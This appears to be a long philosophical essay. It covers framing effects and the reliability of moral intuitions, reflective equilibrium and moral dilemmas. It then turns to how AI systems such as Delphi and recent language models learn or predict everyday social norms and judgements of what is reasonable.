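Sinnott-Armstrong's target is moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without inferring them from other beliefs. In this debate, an intuition is any moral belief that someone holds without such an inference, even if it took careful thought to reach. Intuitionists differ about what justifies these beliefs. According to Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Russ Shafer-Landau thinks it is enough that a reliable process produced the belief, while Robert Audi requires a certain kind of reflection. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument would count against both views. In 2008 he set it out roughly as follows:

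1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where those intuitions are unreliable, and they ought to know this, the intuitions are not justified unless other beliefs confirm them.
2. Moral intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that they are.
5. Therefore, moral intuitions in those circumstances are not justified unless other beliefs confirm them.

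Framing effects are evidence that moral judgements are unreliable, because two contradictory answers cannot both be correct. Suppose a woman reads that diverting a trolley would "kill" one man, and judges it wrong. If she had read that it would "save" five, she would have judged it right. The facts are the same, so one of these judgements must be mistaken, even if nobody can say which.

So far the conclusion covers only the circumstances in which framing effects occur. To extend it to all moral intuitions, Sinnott-Armstrong argues that people who know about framing effects should assign a large probability of error to moral intuitions in general. They should apply that probability to each particular intuition until they have a special reason to think it less likely to be wrong than the rest.

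Sinnott-Armstrong compares judging a moral intuition to judging whether a glass of wine bought in California is local. If 60% of the wine sold there is local, a customer who knows nothing else about her glass should put the chance that it is local at 60%. She should lower that estimate only if she has further information, such as that the wine came from a shop whose stock is 99% Italian. Likewise, someone who has no evidence that a particular intuition is safer than average should not trust it. Someone with such evidence can trust it, but the belief then depends on the evidence. *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* presents this choice as the core of the argument. Either way, Sinnott-Armstrong concludes, no moral intuition is justified on its own.

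Regina Rini argued in 2013 that people can't find out which of their intuitions are unreliable by examining their own minds, because they cannot identify all the influences on their judgements and may wrongly believe they have set those influences aside. Training in philosophy does not seem to solve the problem. *Framing Effects*, a set of lecture notes, describes a 2020 study in which philosophers were more willing to endorse killing one person to save nine when they had five options than when they had six. Presumably few of them would have given the number of options as a reason.

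Sinnott-Armstrong and his co-authors say that people can still justify moral beliefs by inference. But it is unclear where such an inference could start, because facts alone don't settle a moral question. At least one of the supporting beliefs will have to be moral, and it will need support in turn.

### How much error is too much

Shafer-Landau replied that some moral beliefs are safe from framing effects. He said that no change of wording or context would alter his belief that it is wrong to deliberately torture, humiliate and rape a child. Sinnott-Armstrong could answer that Shafer-Landau is now relying on evidence that this belief is stable.

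Demaree-Cotton rejects this answer, because removing a reason for doubt is different from supplying a reason for belief. Suppose a man sees a red wall, and a friend warns him that the lighting may be red. He removes the doubt by checking that the light is white, but his reason for believing that the wall is red is still that it looks red. Similarly, learning that framing effects are weak could protect a moral intuition from an objection without becoming the reason for holding that intuition.

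Demaree-Cotton also thinks that the argument needs stronger evidence. Eyesight sometimes misleads people too, but they are still justified in believing most of what they see. Sinnott-Armstrong therefore has to show that framing is *likely* to determine a person's answer, and he suggests that a 45% chance of error would be too high. To estimate the actual chance, Demaree-Cotton compared the results of published experiments. In one, by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man sells a car and lies about a defect. Of the people who read about a stranger buying the car first, 88% judged it worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton took the 22-point difference as the chance that order determined a participant's answer. Across the experiments that found an effect, the average was about 20%.

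McDonald and colleagues criticise this estimate for treating the difference between two groups as the share of people who would change their answer. Demaree-Cotton describes answers that framing leaves unchanged 80% of the time as 80% reliable, but even if the 80% figure is right, a stable answer can be wrong. If 20% of people would change their answer when the order changes, each of them is wrong in one of the two orders, so at least 10% of answers are wrong on average across the two orders. The experiments do not show how many of the stable answers are correct.

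Outside a laboratory, several irrelevant influences may also act at once. If three independent influences each had a 20% chance of determining a person's answer, the chance that none of them did would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Demaree-Cotton acknowledged this possibility but knew of no experiments on how such influences combine. She expected framing effects to be weaker in everyday life because people have firmer opinions about ordinary wrongs than about trolley problems.

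How much error is acceptable also depends on the consequences. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, argue that framing would cause trouble even if it affected as few judgements as its critics think. They point out that an error rate that would not matter in a hypothetical case might be too high when a mistaken judgement could break up a family. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, adds that framing can change how strong an intuition is without reversing it, which could matter when someone has to decide which of two conflicting intuitions to give up. These are good reasons to look for further support before acting on an important verdict, but they do not show that the verdict was unjustified.

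Joshua May thinks any sweeping argument of this kind will fail. In *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, May (2019) argues that it is hard both to identify a morally irrelevant influence and to show that many moral beliefs are mainly based on it. A bad smell is irrelevant to whether an act is wrong, but it hardly affects people's verdicts. Disgust at a corrupt politician may affect them a good deal, but it is a response to the corruption, which is relevant. May groups framing effects with bad smells because they leave most verdicts unchanged. In *Defending optimistic rationalism*, he describes his optimism as only of the "glass half full" sort.

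An irrelevant influence may also work by drawing attention to something relevant. Demaree-Cotton argues in *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology* that whether such an influence discredits a belief depends on how it produces its effect. For example, Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann propose that one trolley case can highlight part of the causal structure of the next. Someone who has just imagined pushing a man to his death may think more about the man on the side track. This would make the order effect less arbitrary, but it would also mean people who read the cases in the other order had overlooked something. Considering the cases in both orders would remedy this.

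The evidence supports Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion about some intuitions but not all. People always know more about a moral belief than that it is moral. They usually know whether the question seems easy, whether they stand to gain from the answer, and whether others agree. In the kidney study, answers to easy questions almost never changed, so it would be a mistake to assume they are wrong as often as answers to hard ones. But when someone's only support for a verdict on a hard dilemma is that it seems right, it is fair to demand further reasons.

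### Distrusting only some intuitions

Singer and Greene argue more selectively, using pairs of cases in which people's judgements seem to respond to something that cannot matter morally. One pair is the switch and footbridge cases. Greene thinks people object to pushing the victim off the footbridge partly because it involves "personal force", meaning that the bystander's own muscles directly move the victim.

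The other pair comes from Singer. Most people think it would be wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to avoid ruining one's clothes. Few think it equally wrong to spend the price of those clothes on oneself when the money could save a child in a distant country. Greene suggests that people respond to physical distance. According to Raia, Greene thinks both reactions have evolutionary origins, because early humans had to control violence within their own groups and could not know about suffering far away. Singer makes a similar point about the trolley cases. People have always been able to kill by hand, and have been able to kill by throwing a railway switch for only about two centuries, but this can hardly make one killing worse than the other.

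The argument about the footbridge has three steps:

1. People judge the push to be worse than throwing the switch because the push involves personal force.
2. Personal force makes no moral difference.
3. Therefore, people should not let this reaction outweigh the lives that the push would save.

In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, Greene (2014) concludes that a better understanding of moral psychology favours some forms of consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their outcomes. He also regards deontological philosophy as largely a rationalisation of emotional reactions. Heinzelmann (2018), in *Deontology Defended*, treats this claim as central to Greene's case.

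The first step might be wrong if people object to the push only because they doubt that it would work. Greene (2010) reports a test of this explanation in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, a reply to a critic, which he describes as work in progress. He and his co-workers asked people what they thought would really happen in each case. When they adjusted for these expectations, the difference between people's judgements of the switch and footbridge cases shrank by only about 10%.

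May objects that, in the same research, pushing matters mainly when the agent intends the harm or uses it as a means. Utilitarians think that intention makes no difference to whether an act is right, but their opponents disagree, so Greene cannot simply assume the utilitarian view. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study helps to separate personal force from intention, because people disapproved less of dropping the victim with a lever than of pushing him. The lever removes the personal force but not the intention to use him as a means. Personal force therefore seems to add to people's disapproval, but some disapproval remains without it.

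Even if personal force explained the whole difference, the argument would show only that the two cases deserve the same verdict. Someone could be consistent by approving of both acts or by rejecting both. Judith Jarvis Thomson defended throwing the switch in 1985 but concluded in 2008 that the bystander may not throw it either. Greene therefore needs a further reason to trust the verdict that saves more lives. He argues that it comes from controlled reasoning and that feelings trained in ordinary life are a poor guide to such an unusual case. The evidence linking reasoning to utilitarian answers is weak, and Kahane notes that inferring the causes of whole philosophical theories from people's answers about trolleys would be a further, speculative step. The point about unusual cases is stronger, but it also applies to the switch case, since hardly anyone has had to divert a trolley.

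### Berker's objection and Greene's reply

Greene was answering the philosopher Selim Berker, whose *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) argues that attempts to draw moral conclusions from brain research face a dilemma. Some argue that deontological intuitions are untrustworthy because they come from emotion or evolution. This is a bad inference, since sympathy is also an emotion and the ability to reason also evolved. Others argue that these intuitions respond to morally irrelevant features. This is a better argument, but a brain scan can't show that a feature is morally irrelevant. That takes a moral judgement, and Berker thinks the argument then rests entirely on that judgement.

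Kahane draws a distinction that supports part of this objection. The claim that an intuition responds to personal force is about what affects people's verdicts, whereas the dual-process theory is about the mental processes that produce those verdicts. Either could be true without the other, so experimenters could discover the effect of personal force by changing the stories and comparing people's answers, without scanning anyone's brain.

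Greene accepts that he needs a moral premise but argues that scientific findings are still useful. He gives the example of research showing that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions about whether to impose the death penalty. Given the moral premise that race ought to be irrelevant, some of these decisions are unfair. No experiment supports that premise, but someone who accepted it and had never seen the research would not know that juries were violating it. Greene adds that brain scans are only one of several kinds of evidence for his theory, and that he has never tried to draw moral conclusions from them alone.

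Greene is right that psychology can contribute to a moral argument in this way, and Berker is right that the contribution need not come from neuroscience. How much psychology contributes depends on whether people already agree about the moral premise. Almost everyone in the argument about juries agrees that race should not matter. Most philosophers would probably also agree that using one's muscles does not matter in itself, so evidence about personal force should carry some weight with them. But they disagree about whether it matters that someone uses a man's death as a means, and showing that people respond to this cannot settle that disagreement.

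May also accepts that selective arguments can succeed. Suppose researchers showed that people think harming pets is wrong but factory farming is acceptable mainly because pets are cute. Few people would defend cuteness as a moral reason, so the finding would challenge anyone who held both views. May thinks most arguments of this kind lack enough evidence so far.

### Reflective equilibrium

A person who learns that two of their judgements conflict still has to decide which one to change. The best-known method for deciding is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It begins with "considered judgements", which a person makes confidently, calmly and without a personal stake in the answer. The person then looks for principles that would explain these judgements. If a principle conflicts with a judgement, the person revises whichever seems less credible,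 and continues until the principles and judgements all fit together.

Suppose the woman whose colleague took credit for her analysis accepts the principle that people should always name whoever did the work they present, but thinks she did nothing wrong when she presented an intern's figures without naming him. She could decide that she did wrong, or narrow the principle to cover only substantial work. If she narrows it, she must apply the new version to her colleague too, and ask whether her own analysis was substantial enough. Each change affects her other judgements, which makes it harder to choose a principle just because it suits her in one case.

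In "wide" reflective equilibrium, people also consider rival moral theories and relevant facts about the world, which can include psychological findings. If the woman learned that the order of two questions had changed her verdict on one of them, she would have a reason to give that verdict less weight. Singer has argued that unreliable intuitions make reflective equilibrium a poor method, and the philosopher Folke Tersman replied that the wide version can take their unreliability into account.

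Richard Brandt pressed a more serious objection in the 1970s, that a person who starts with prejudices may end up only with better-organised prejudices. For example, a landlord in the 1950s who refuses to let flats to black tenants might believe that owners may choose tenants as they like, and that people are happier living among their own kind. He might also think that anyone who disagrees is making trouble, and so dismiss complaints from the people he turns away. His beliefs would be wrong even though they fit together well.

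A second landlord has the same rule, but one day he lets a flat to a black nurse because he likes her and she needs somewhere to live. He feels he did the right thing, although he still believes in his rule. He is less consistent than the first landlord, but he has treated one person better. If he had to become consistent that evening, he might well evict her, because he has believed in the rule for longer and never questioned it. He would do better to live with the conflict for a while, get to know his tenant, and ask himself what the rule is for.

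So consistency is not enough to make someone's moral views right, and demanding it immediately can be a mistake. But the second landlord still has a problem, since he cannot fairly keep accepting some tenants and refusing others based on whom he likes.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium can reply that the first landlord has not followed the method properly. He has a stake in the answer, and he has not considered the case against his rule. Many prejudices would not survive an honest attempt to do so, though some might. But any other method also needs a starting point. Singer's starts from the conviction that everyone's interests matter equally, which other people may reject.

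### Conflicting obligations

Someone using reflective equilibrium takes a conflict between moral judgements as a sign that at least one needs revising. Bernard Williams and Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that this is not always so, because a person can have two real obligations and be unable to meet both.

Williams made the case in *Ethical Consistency* (1965). Suppose a doctor has promised to be at her daughter's concert, and a patient who depends on her collapses an hour before it starts. She seems to have contradictory beliefs about what she ought to do, but only if two further principles are true:

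1. She ought to go to the concert.
2. She ought to treat the patient.
3. If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both.
4. Therefore, she ought to go to the concert and treat the patient.
5. She cannot do both.
6. If she cannot do something, it is false that she ought to do it.
7. Therefore, it is false that she ought to go to the concert and treat the patient.

The contradiction is between lines 4 and 7. Williams avoids it by rejecting line 3, the principle that separate obligations combine into one. The doctor can then consistently believe that each obligation is real.

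He also compared conflicts between obligations with conflicts between beliefs. Someone who finds she believes both that a train leaves at eight and that it leaves at nine will become less sure of at least one of these times. The doctor has no such reason to doubt her obligation to keep her promise. If she treats the patient, she may reasonably regret missing the concert and feel that she owes her daughter something.

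Followers of W. D. Ross would say instead that the promise gave the doctor only a "prima facie" duty, which would have been her actual duty if nothing more important had come up. Once the patient collapsed, she had just one actual duty. Her regret doesn't prove otherwise, because people can regret events that were not their fault, as a careful driver might after killing a child who ran into the road. But her daughter seems to have a claim to an explanation, and perhaps to some of her mother's time next weekend. Ross's followers can say this is a new duty, while Williams can say it is what remains of the old one. Both agree that the doctor was not confused to feel the force of her promise.

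In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), Marcus argued that a set of rules is consistent if there are possible circumstances in which people could follow them all. She gave the example of a card game in which two players each turn over a card. Black cards beat red cards, and high cards beat low ones. If one player turns over a red ace and the other a black two, the rules give opposite results. But the cards could fall so that this never happens and the players finish the game, so Marcus called the rules consistent.

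Moral principles can be consistent in the same sense and still conflict in a particular case. Even a single principle can conflict with itself, for example when someone has made two promises and has time to keep only one. Marcus concluded that dilemmas do not show that people's principles are confused, and that people should try to arrange their lives and institutions to avoid such conflicts. The doctor's hospital, for instance, could make sure that a colleague was on call.

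These arguments explain why someone might reasonably feel that both options in a sacrificial dilemma are wrong, but they do not justify framing effects. A person who feels two obligations strongly may be easy to sway, yet the obligations stay the same whether the dilemma is worded in terms of lives saved or lives lost.

### Using inconsistent answers as a standard

These questions matter in practice when someone collects people's moral answers to use as a standard. A hospital might do this to write rules for allocating kidneys, or a developer might do it to train or test a language model. The collector can average the answers, filter them, ask people to reflect first, or record their indecision. Each option requires assumptions about morality as well as about data.

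Averaging people's moral judgements works well if their errors are independent and they are more often right than wrong. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Asking more people therefore makes a conclusion based on a shared prejudice look more certain. Asking everyone the question in the same words can have the same effect, because the wording pushes all their answers in the same direction.

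The collector could use several wordings and average the results, but would then have to decide how often to use each one. At the rates Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers, about 56% of a group will choose the gamble in problems like the disease problem if half of them read about deaths and half about lives saved. If three-quarters read about lives saved, only about 44% will, which reverses the majority. Averaging also assumes that people have an underlying opinion that the wordings distort. *Framing Effects* quotes Daniel Kahneman, who thinks that in some cases they have none.

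A majority can also be inconsistent when every individual is consistent. Suppose three managers rank a children's ward, a cancer unit and a hospice:

| Manager | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Children's ward | Cancer unit | Hospice |
| B | Cancer unit | Hospice | Children's ward |
| C | Hospice | Children's ward | Cancer unit |

Three people prefer the ward to the unit, the unit to the hospice, and the hospice to the ward, each by two votes to one. These preferences form a cycle, so someone still has to choose a rule for breaking it.

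Filtering means keeping only the answers that stay the same when the wording changes or when people answer again a week later. This removes careless answers, but it assumes that stable answers are more likely to be right. The first landlord would pass the filter and the second might fail it. Filtering people could also leave a small and unusual group, since fewer than half the participants in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study gave stable answers to all six dilemmas. Filtering questions instead would keep the easy ones and leave the hospital without guidance on the hard choices for which it wanted a standard.

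Asking people to reflect before they answer assumes that reflection improves their answers. It sometimes does, especially when people meet an argument they had not considered. But reflection did not reduce order effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, and the veil of ignorance and a search for reasons shift answers in different directions, so whoever collects the answers partly determines them by choosing the instructions. It would help to present objections from several sides and report the answers from before and after reflection, so that others can see what changed.

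Recording indecision keeps information that the other methods discard. If a developer keeps only the majority answer to each question, a split of 53% to 47% looks the same in the training data as one of 99% to 1%. Keeping the percentages would help, but the developer also has to ask the same people more than once, as the kidney study did, to learn whether they are torn or consistently disagree with one another. People should also be able to answer that either option is acceptable, in which case they might be content to toss a coin, or that both are wrong, in which case they might want to look for another option.

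This method assumes that whoever uses the standard can do something sensible with an undecided answer. A language model could explain the disagreement and leave the decision to the person asking, but a hospital with one kidney to transplant has to choose who gets it. If it draws lots between two patients, it treats their claims as equal. That is reasonable if most people were torn between the patients, but harder to defend if half firmly believed that one had the better claim and half firmly believed that the other did.

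## What a moral reasoner must know about everyday social behaviour

A hospital that allocates kidneys can list the facts it will take into account, such as a patient's age and time on the waiting list. In most everyday situations, nobody supplies such a list. Suppose five people are queuing at a deli to order lunch. A man who is already eating his soup drops his spoon, walks past all five and asks the cashier for another. Most people would probably see nothing wrong with this, and would hardly notice how much they had to know to judge it. A machine given only the rule against jumping queues would classify his action as wrong.

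### What the verdict depends on

The table lists what someone has to know about the deli, with a change to each fact that might alter the verdict.

| What one must know | At the deli | A change that might alter the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of situation | People are queuing to order food | They are queuing for the last clean spoons |
| Roles | He is a customer whom the cashier has already served | He has just walked in from the street |
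| Ownership | The deli lends a spoon to anyone who buys soup | He takes a spoon from another customer's tray |
| What people expect | Customers order in turn, but may ask for small things | A sign says that every request must wait its turn |
| What the rule is for | It shares out the waiting fairly, and he has done his share | He wants a second bowl of soup |
| Accepted exceptions | People may replace something they have dropped | He dropped his spoon on purpose to get served first |
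| What others believe and feel | Those at the back may think he is pushing in | He holds up the dirty spoon and apologises |
| How serious a breach would be | It would cost ten seconds and earn him a frown | The queue is for a scarce medicine |
| Local custom | People here form a line | People crowd round the counter and call out their orders |

These facts also affect one another. A woman at the back who did not see the spoon fall may be annoyed. Her annoyance comes from a false belief, so it does not make the man's act wrong, but it gives him a reason to explain himself. To notice that reason, he has to work out what she could see from where she stood and what she will conclude from it.

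In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a rule as a social norm in a group if enough people know about it and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must expect most others to follow it (an empirical expectation), and they must believe that most others think they ought to follow it and may penalise them if they don't (a normative expectation).

The people in the deli wait their turn because others are waiting and would object if they didn't. If everyone else began crowding the counter, most of them would stop waiting too. People put up umbrellas in the rain whatever others do or think, so carrying an umbrella is a common habit but not a social norm. Someone who would never steal, even if everyone around him did, is following a personal moral rule, because his preference doesn't depend on what others do or expect of him.

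A machine therefore could not learn norms just by recording what people do. Asking people what they approve of would not be enough either, because people misjudge what others approve of. In a 1993 study at Princeton University, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that students typically thought other students were more comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they themselves were. A norm can survive this way with little private support. People may also follow one kind of expectation over the other when the two conflict. In 2009, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao told people who were dividing money what earlier participants had done and what those participants thought one ought to do. When the two conflicted, people mostly did what others had done.

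### The queue experiments

The spoon example comes from an experiment that Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and their co-workers report in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read short stories set in one of three queues, at a deli, a single toilet or airport security, and said whether it was acceptable to go to the front. The 25 stories included a customer who wants more tap water, one who wants to buy another soda, and a traveller whose flight leaves in 20 minutes.

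If people applied the rule "no cutting in line", nearly all of them would have said no to every story. A slightly better rule would let people go first unless they want the main thing the queue is for, which at the deli means buying something. That rule would let someone get a spoon but not a soda. But it would also let a customer hold everyone up with questions about a catering order for next week, and would make a diabetic who urgently needs sugar wait. The participants' answers fit neither rule, because approval varied by degrees from story to story and either rule would have produced a clear yes or no.

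Participants also rated, from −50 to +50, how much better or worse off each act would leave the people in the queue and the person who went first, and how everyone would fare if all people in that situation did the same. The last rating, which measures universalisation, correlated most strongly with the verdicts. The benefit to the person who went first had no detectable influence on them. That is surprising, since the diabetic's case seems to depend on how badly she needs the sugar. Perhaps a general question about being "better off" does not capture urgency.

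The correlation with universalisation is hard to interpret because the same people gave the ratings and the verdicts. Someone who already disapproved of the soda buyer may have concluded that it would be bad if everyone did the same. *When it's not out of line to get out of line* describes a design that avoids this problem. People watch computer-controlled figures queue for water and judge those that leave the line. The researchers use a simulation to determine what would happen if every figure headed straight for the water.

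In the deli study, people's verdicts about the airport also differed from those about the other two places. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* suggests that people may sometimes decide based on the location alone. However, each place had its own set of stories, so the difference may come from the reasons the characters gave for going first.

The researchers then built a computer model with three layers: facts about the scene, estimates of who gains and loses, and a verdict. Some facts affect the verdict directly, as a quick rule would, and others only through the estimates. The model predicted participants' answers better than most of the standard machine-learning methods they tried. But the researchers had chosen the facts for it, including what each queue was for, and they acknowledge that people could reasonably disagree about that. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) tests language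 models on a later set of stories, including one about a customer whose apple turned out to be rotten. She wants an apple, which is what the queue is for, but she has already waited once and not received a good one. To treat her fairly, a model needs the information that receiving a rotten apple doesn't count as being served.

### Why general principles are not enough

Even a good general principle can be misapplied without this detailed knowledge. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Read literally, such a rule could keep out ambulances and wheelchairs but let in drones, which may be just as dangerous and disruptive. Few people would make these mistakes, because they know what a park is for.

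More abstract principles depend on even more background knowledge. "Do not insult people" is no help to a newcomer who doesn't know what counts as an insult. In one office everyone calls the director by her first name and using her title would sound sarcastic, while in another using her first name would be an insult. If the newcomer tried to follow "do not hurt people's feelings" instead, she would still need to know the office's norms to predict whether using the director's first name would hurt her feelings. She would also judge some cases differently, because an honest review can hurt someone without insulting them.

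Philosophers' principles also don't supply the facts needed to judge what happens in the deli. A utilitarian has to know how long the man with the spoon will hold up the queue and how much people will mind. A Kantian has to describe the man's act before asking whether everyone could do it, and the answer may depend on whether the act is described as "jumping a queue" or "replacing a dropped spoon". A contractualist has to know what the people waiting would agree to. People can still use principles to show that a norm is unfair, or to decide what to do when no norm covers the case.

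### Attempts to write the knowledge down

Early researchers in artificial intelligence tried to write down knowledge of everyday social behaviour by hand. In *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977), Roger Schank and Robert Abelson defined a script as a standard sequence of events in a familiar situation. Their restaurant script had roles such as customer and waiter, props such as a menu, and scenes for entering, ordering, eating and leaving. A program with this script could infer that a man who ordered soup and left a tip had eaten the soup. But somebody had to write a script for every kind of situation and add a branch for every departure from the standard sequence, such as a dropped spoon.

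Later projects paid large numbers of people to supply the knowledge instead. For Social Chemistry 101 (2020), Maxwell Forbes and his co-workers showed people about 104,000 one-line situations, many from online forums and an advice column, and collected 292,000 "rules of thumb", such as that it is rude to make loud noises early in the morning. These rules left out much of the context. NormBank (2023), by Caleb Ziems and his co-workers, added some of it with 155,000 norms that specify a setting, such as a restaurant, and conditions such as people's roles, their ages or the country. It can therefore record that walking into the kitchen is normal for a waiter but not for a customer.

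In 2021, Liwei Jiang and her co-workers trained Delphi, a language model, to give a short verdict on any act a user typed in. They used 1.7 million moral judgements compiled from Social Chemistry 101 and several other collections. Its verdicts were that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save your child is okay, and that killing one to please your child is wrong. In the researchers' tests, people accepted 92.1% of Delphi's answers to new questions, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a general language model without this training. Members of the public soon found that adding a phrase such as "if it makes everybody happy" could change its verdict on genocide from condemnation to approval.

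Zeerak Talat and colleagues criticised the whole approach in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). One objection was that the training data record some paid workers' opinions of very short descriptions, whereas the system's output reads like a ruling on whether the act is right. A higher score would not answer this objection, because people would still have to decide whose judgements to use and what authority to give them. In their 2025 evaluation in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Jiang and her co-workers described Delphi as a system that predicts US participants' moral judgements. They found that it handled new cases better than ordinary language models did, but had limited awareness of other cultures and reproduced common social biases. They also suggested combining it with explicit moral principles, which might catch errors such as the one about genocide.

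### How well language models predict American norms

General language models have since learned much of this from ordinary text, without a special collection of norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenes, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They used ratings from 555 Americans, who had each judged 50 scenes from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average American rating of each scene, and averaged its answers.

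The estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings (R² = 0.89). On a typical scene they were 0.68 points from the average, closer than any of the 555 participants. When the researchers rounded the estimates to whole numbers to match the participants' scale, two participants did better than the model. Before rounding, three models from later in 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each came closer to the average than at least 98% of participants.

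This comparison favours the models, because they predicted the average while the participants gave their own views. Suppose three people rate a scene 4, 6 and 8. A model that predicts 6 has no error, while two of the three people are off by 2 points, even though they may know what others think. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that a rating of appropriateness is largely a person's estimate of a shared standard.

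The same research group later tested this by giving people the models' task. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, 320 people estimated the average ratings, and six language models still clearly did better than the average person. People tended to guess too close to the ends of the scale, but they made different mistakes, so averaging their guesses greatly improved accuracy. Averaging the estimates of several models helped little, because the models made similar mistakes. Combining people's estimates with the models' was most accurate.

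Some of the models' mistakes are large. GPT-4.5 estimated that people would rate reading in church 2.73, but they rated it 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and scripture, while the model treated reading as a private activity that might disturb a service. If so, the model got the kind of situation wrong, which is the first row of the deli table. GPT-5 rated reading in church too high. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema too low, perhaps because mumbling usually sounds bad, although it is the politest way to talk during a film. They all rated kissing there too high, perhaps because it is common in stories, even though audiences may not like it.

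A model can have a high R² and still make such errors, because most of the variation comes from easy contrasts. Almost anyone would know that fighting in church is less appropriate than laughing in a park. The figure is good evidence that the models have learned a great deal about American norms, but weaker evidence that they judge well in situations where a person would want advice.

### Norms in other societies

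The models do much worse at predicting how norms differ between countries. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, 2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies to rate 150 scenes, each combining one of 15 behaviours with one of ten situations. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, 2026) then asked GPT-5 and three newer models to estimate each scene's average rating in each society.

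Within a single society, the models predicted fairly well which scenes people would find more acceptable, with average correlations between 0.83 and 0.87. They were much worse at predicting which societies would find a given scene more acceptable, with average correlations of only 0.23 to 0.33. People in most places probably think it worse to shout in anger than to talk, so a model can get that right for Ghana or Japan without any information about either country. The models also underestimated how much societies differ, as the spread in their estimates across societies was only 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey.

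Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. People may write more about how countries differ over kissing than over talking, so the models would have had more to learn from. Asking in the local language helped a little, but it did not help any model recover the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where the survey used the same Arabic questionnaire.

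The researchers also asked the models about the scenes without naming a society. Three of the four models gave answers closest to their own answers for the United States. The fourth model's answers were closest to its answers for Australia, with the United States second. A person elsewhere who asks whether something is rude without saying where she lives may therefore get roughly what the model takes to be the American answer.

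One weakness of these comparisons is that the people surveyed were volunteers and, in the average society, 70% were students. But the gap remained when the researchers compared GPT-5's estimates for students with students' own ratings. The models were also poor at estimating how norms had changed over the previous twenty years. Three models' estimates had almost no correlation with the measured changes once scenes about headphones, where the change is well known, were excluded. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates had a correlation of 0.35.

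### What counts as reasonable

Courts also rely on everyday social knowledge when they ask whether someone acted reasonably. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people and 26 language models 25 questions about reasonable amounts, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of the people gave the reasonable amount, and the others gave the ideal one. Each model answered every question 20 times.

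The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers, but varied much less. On the landlord question, most of the models answered 24 hours. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What’s “Reasonable”?* (2026), the university's summary of the study, describes this kind of result as treating a flexible standard like a fixed rule. Some of the typical answers also differed in ways that favoured governments and companies:

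| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

These differences may come from legal texts that few of the participants had read, rather than from a bias towards the powerful. American law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final removal order, and several states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. If the models repeated these figures, their answers reflected the law better than the participants' answers did, but did not reflect what ordinary people consider reasonable, which is often what a court wants to know.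 The researchers also told the models to answer without reasoning and gave them no details of a case, so the study tested their immediate answers and not their ability to apply a standard to particular circumstances.

Patel and colleagues found that the models' answers were slightly closer to those of older, white, male and more educated participants than to those of other participants. A model used to predict what people think may therefore be more accurate for some groups than for others.

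*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) is more optimistic about models as a guide to lay opinion. In more than 10,000 simulated judgements, leading models reproduced several ways ordinary people depart from legal theory. For example, the models, like consumers, rated hidden fees in a contract as more enforceable than fair. This also shows that people can expect a rule to be enforced without thinking it should be.

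In a 2018 study that supplied about half of the Duke questions, the legal scholar Kevin Tobia found that people's idea of a reasonable amount tends to lie between what they think is average and what they think is ideal. Reasonableness therefore seems to combine the two, so knowing how late builders usually finish would not be enough to judge how late they may reasonably finish.

### Whether approval makes an act right

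One of the scenes in the American survey was holding hands in the park. Suppose researchers had asked about it in 1958 and specified that the couple were a black man and a white woman. In a Gallup poll that year, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people, compared with 94% in 2021. The couple would almost certainly have received a very low rating. A model that predicted this would have been accurate about something the couple needed to know, since strangers might have attacked them, but the couple were not doing anything wrong.

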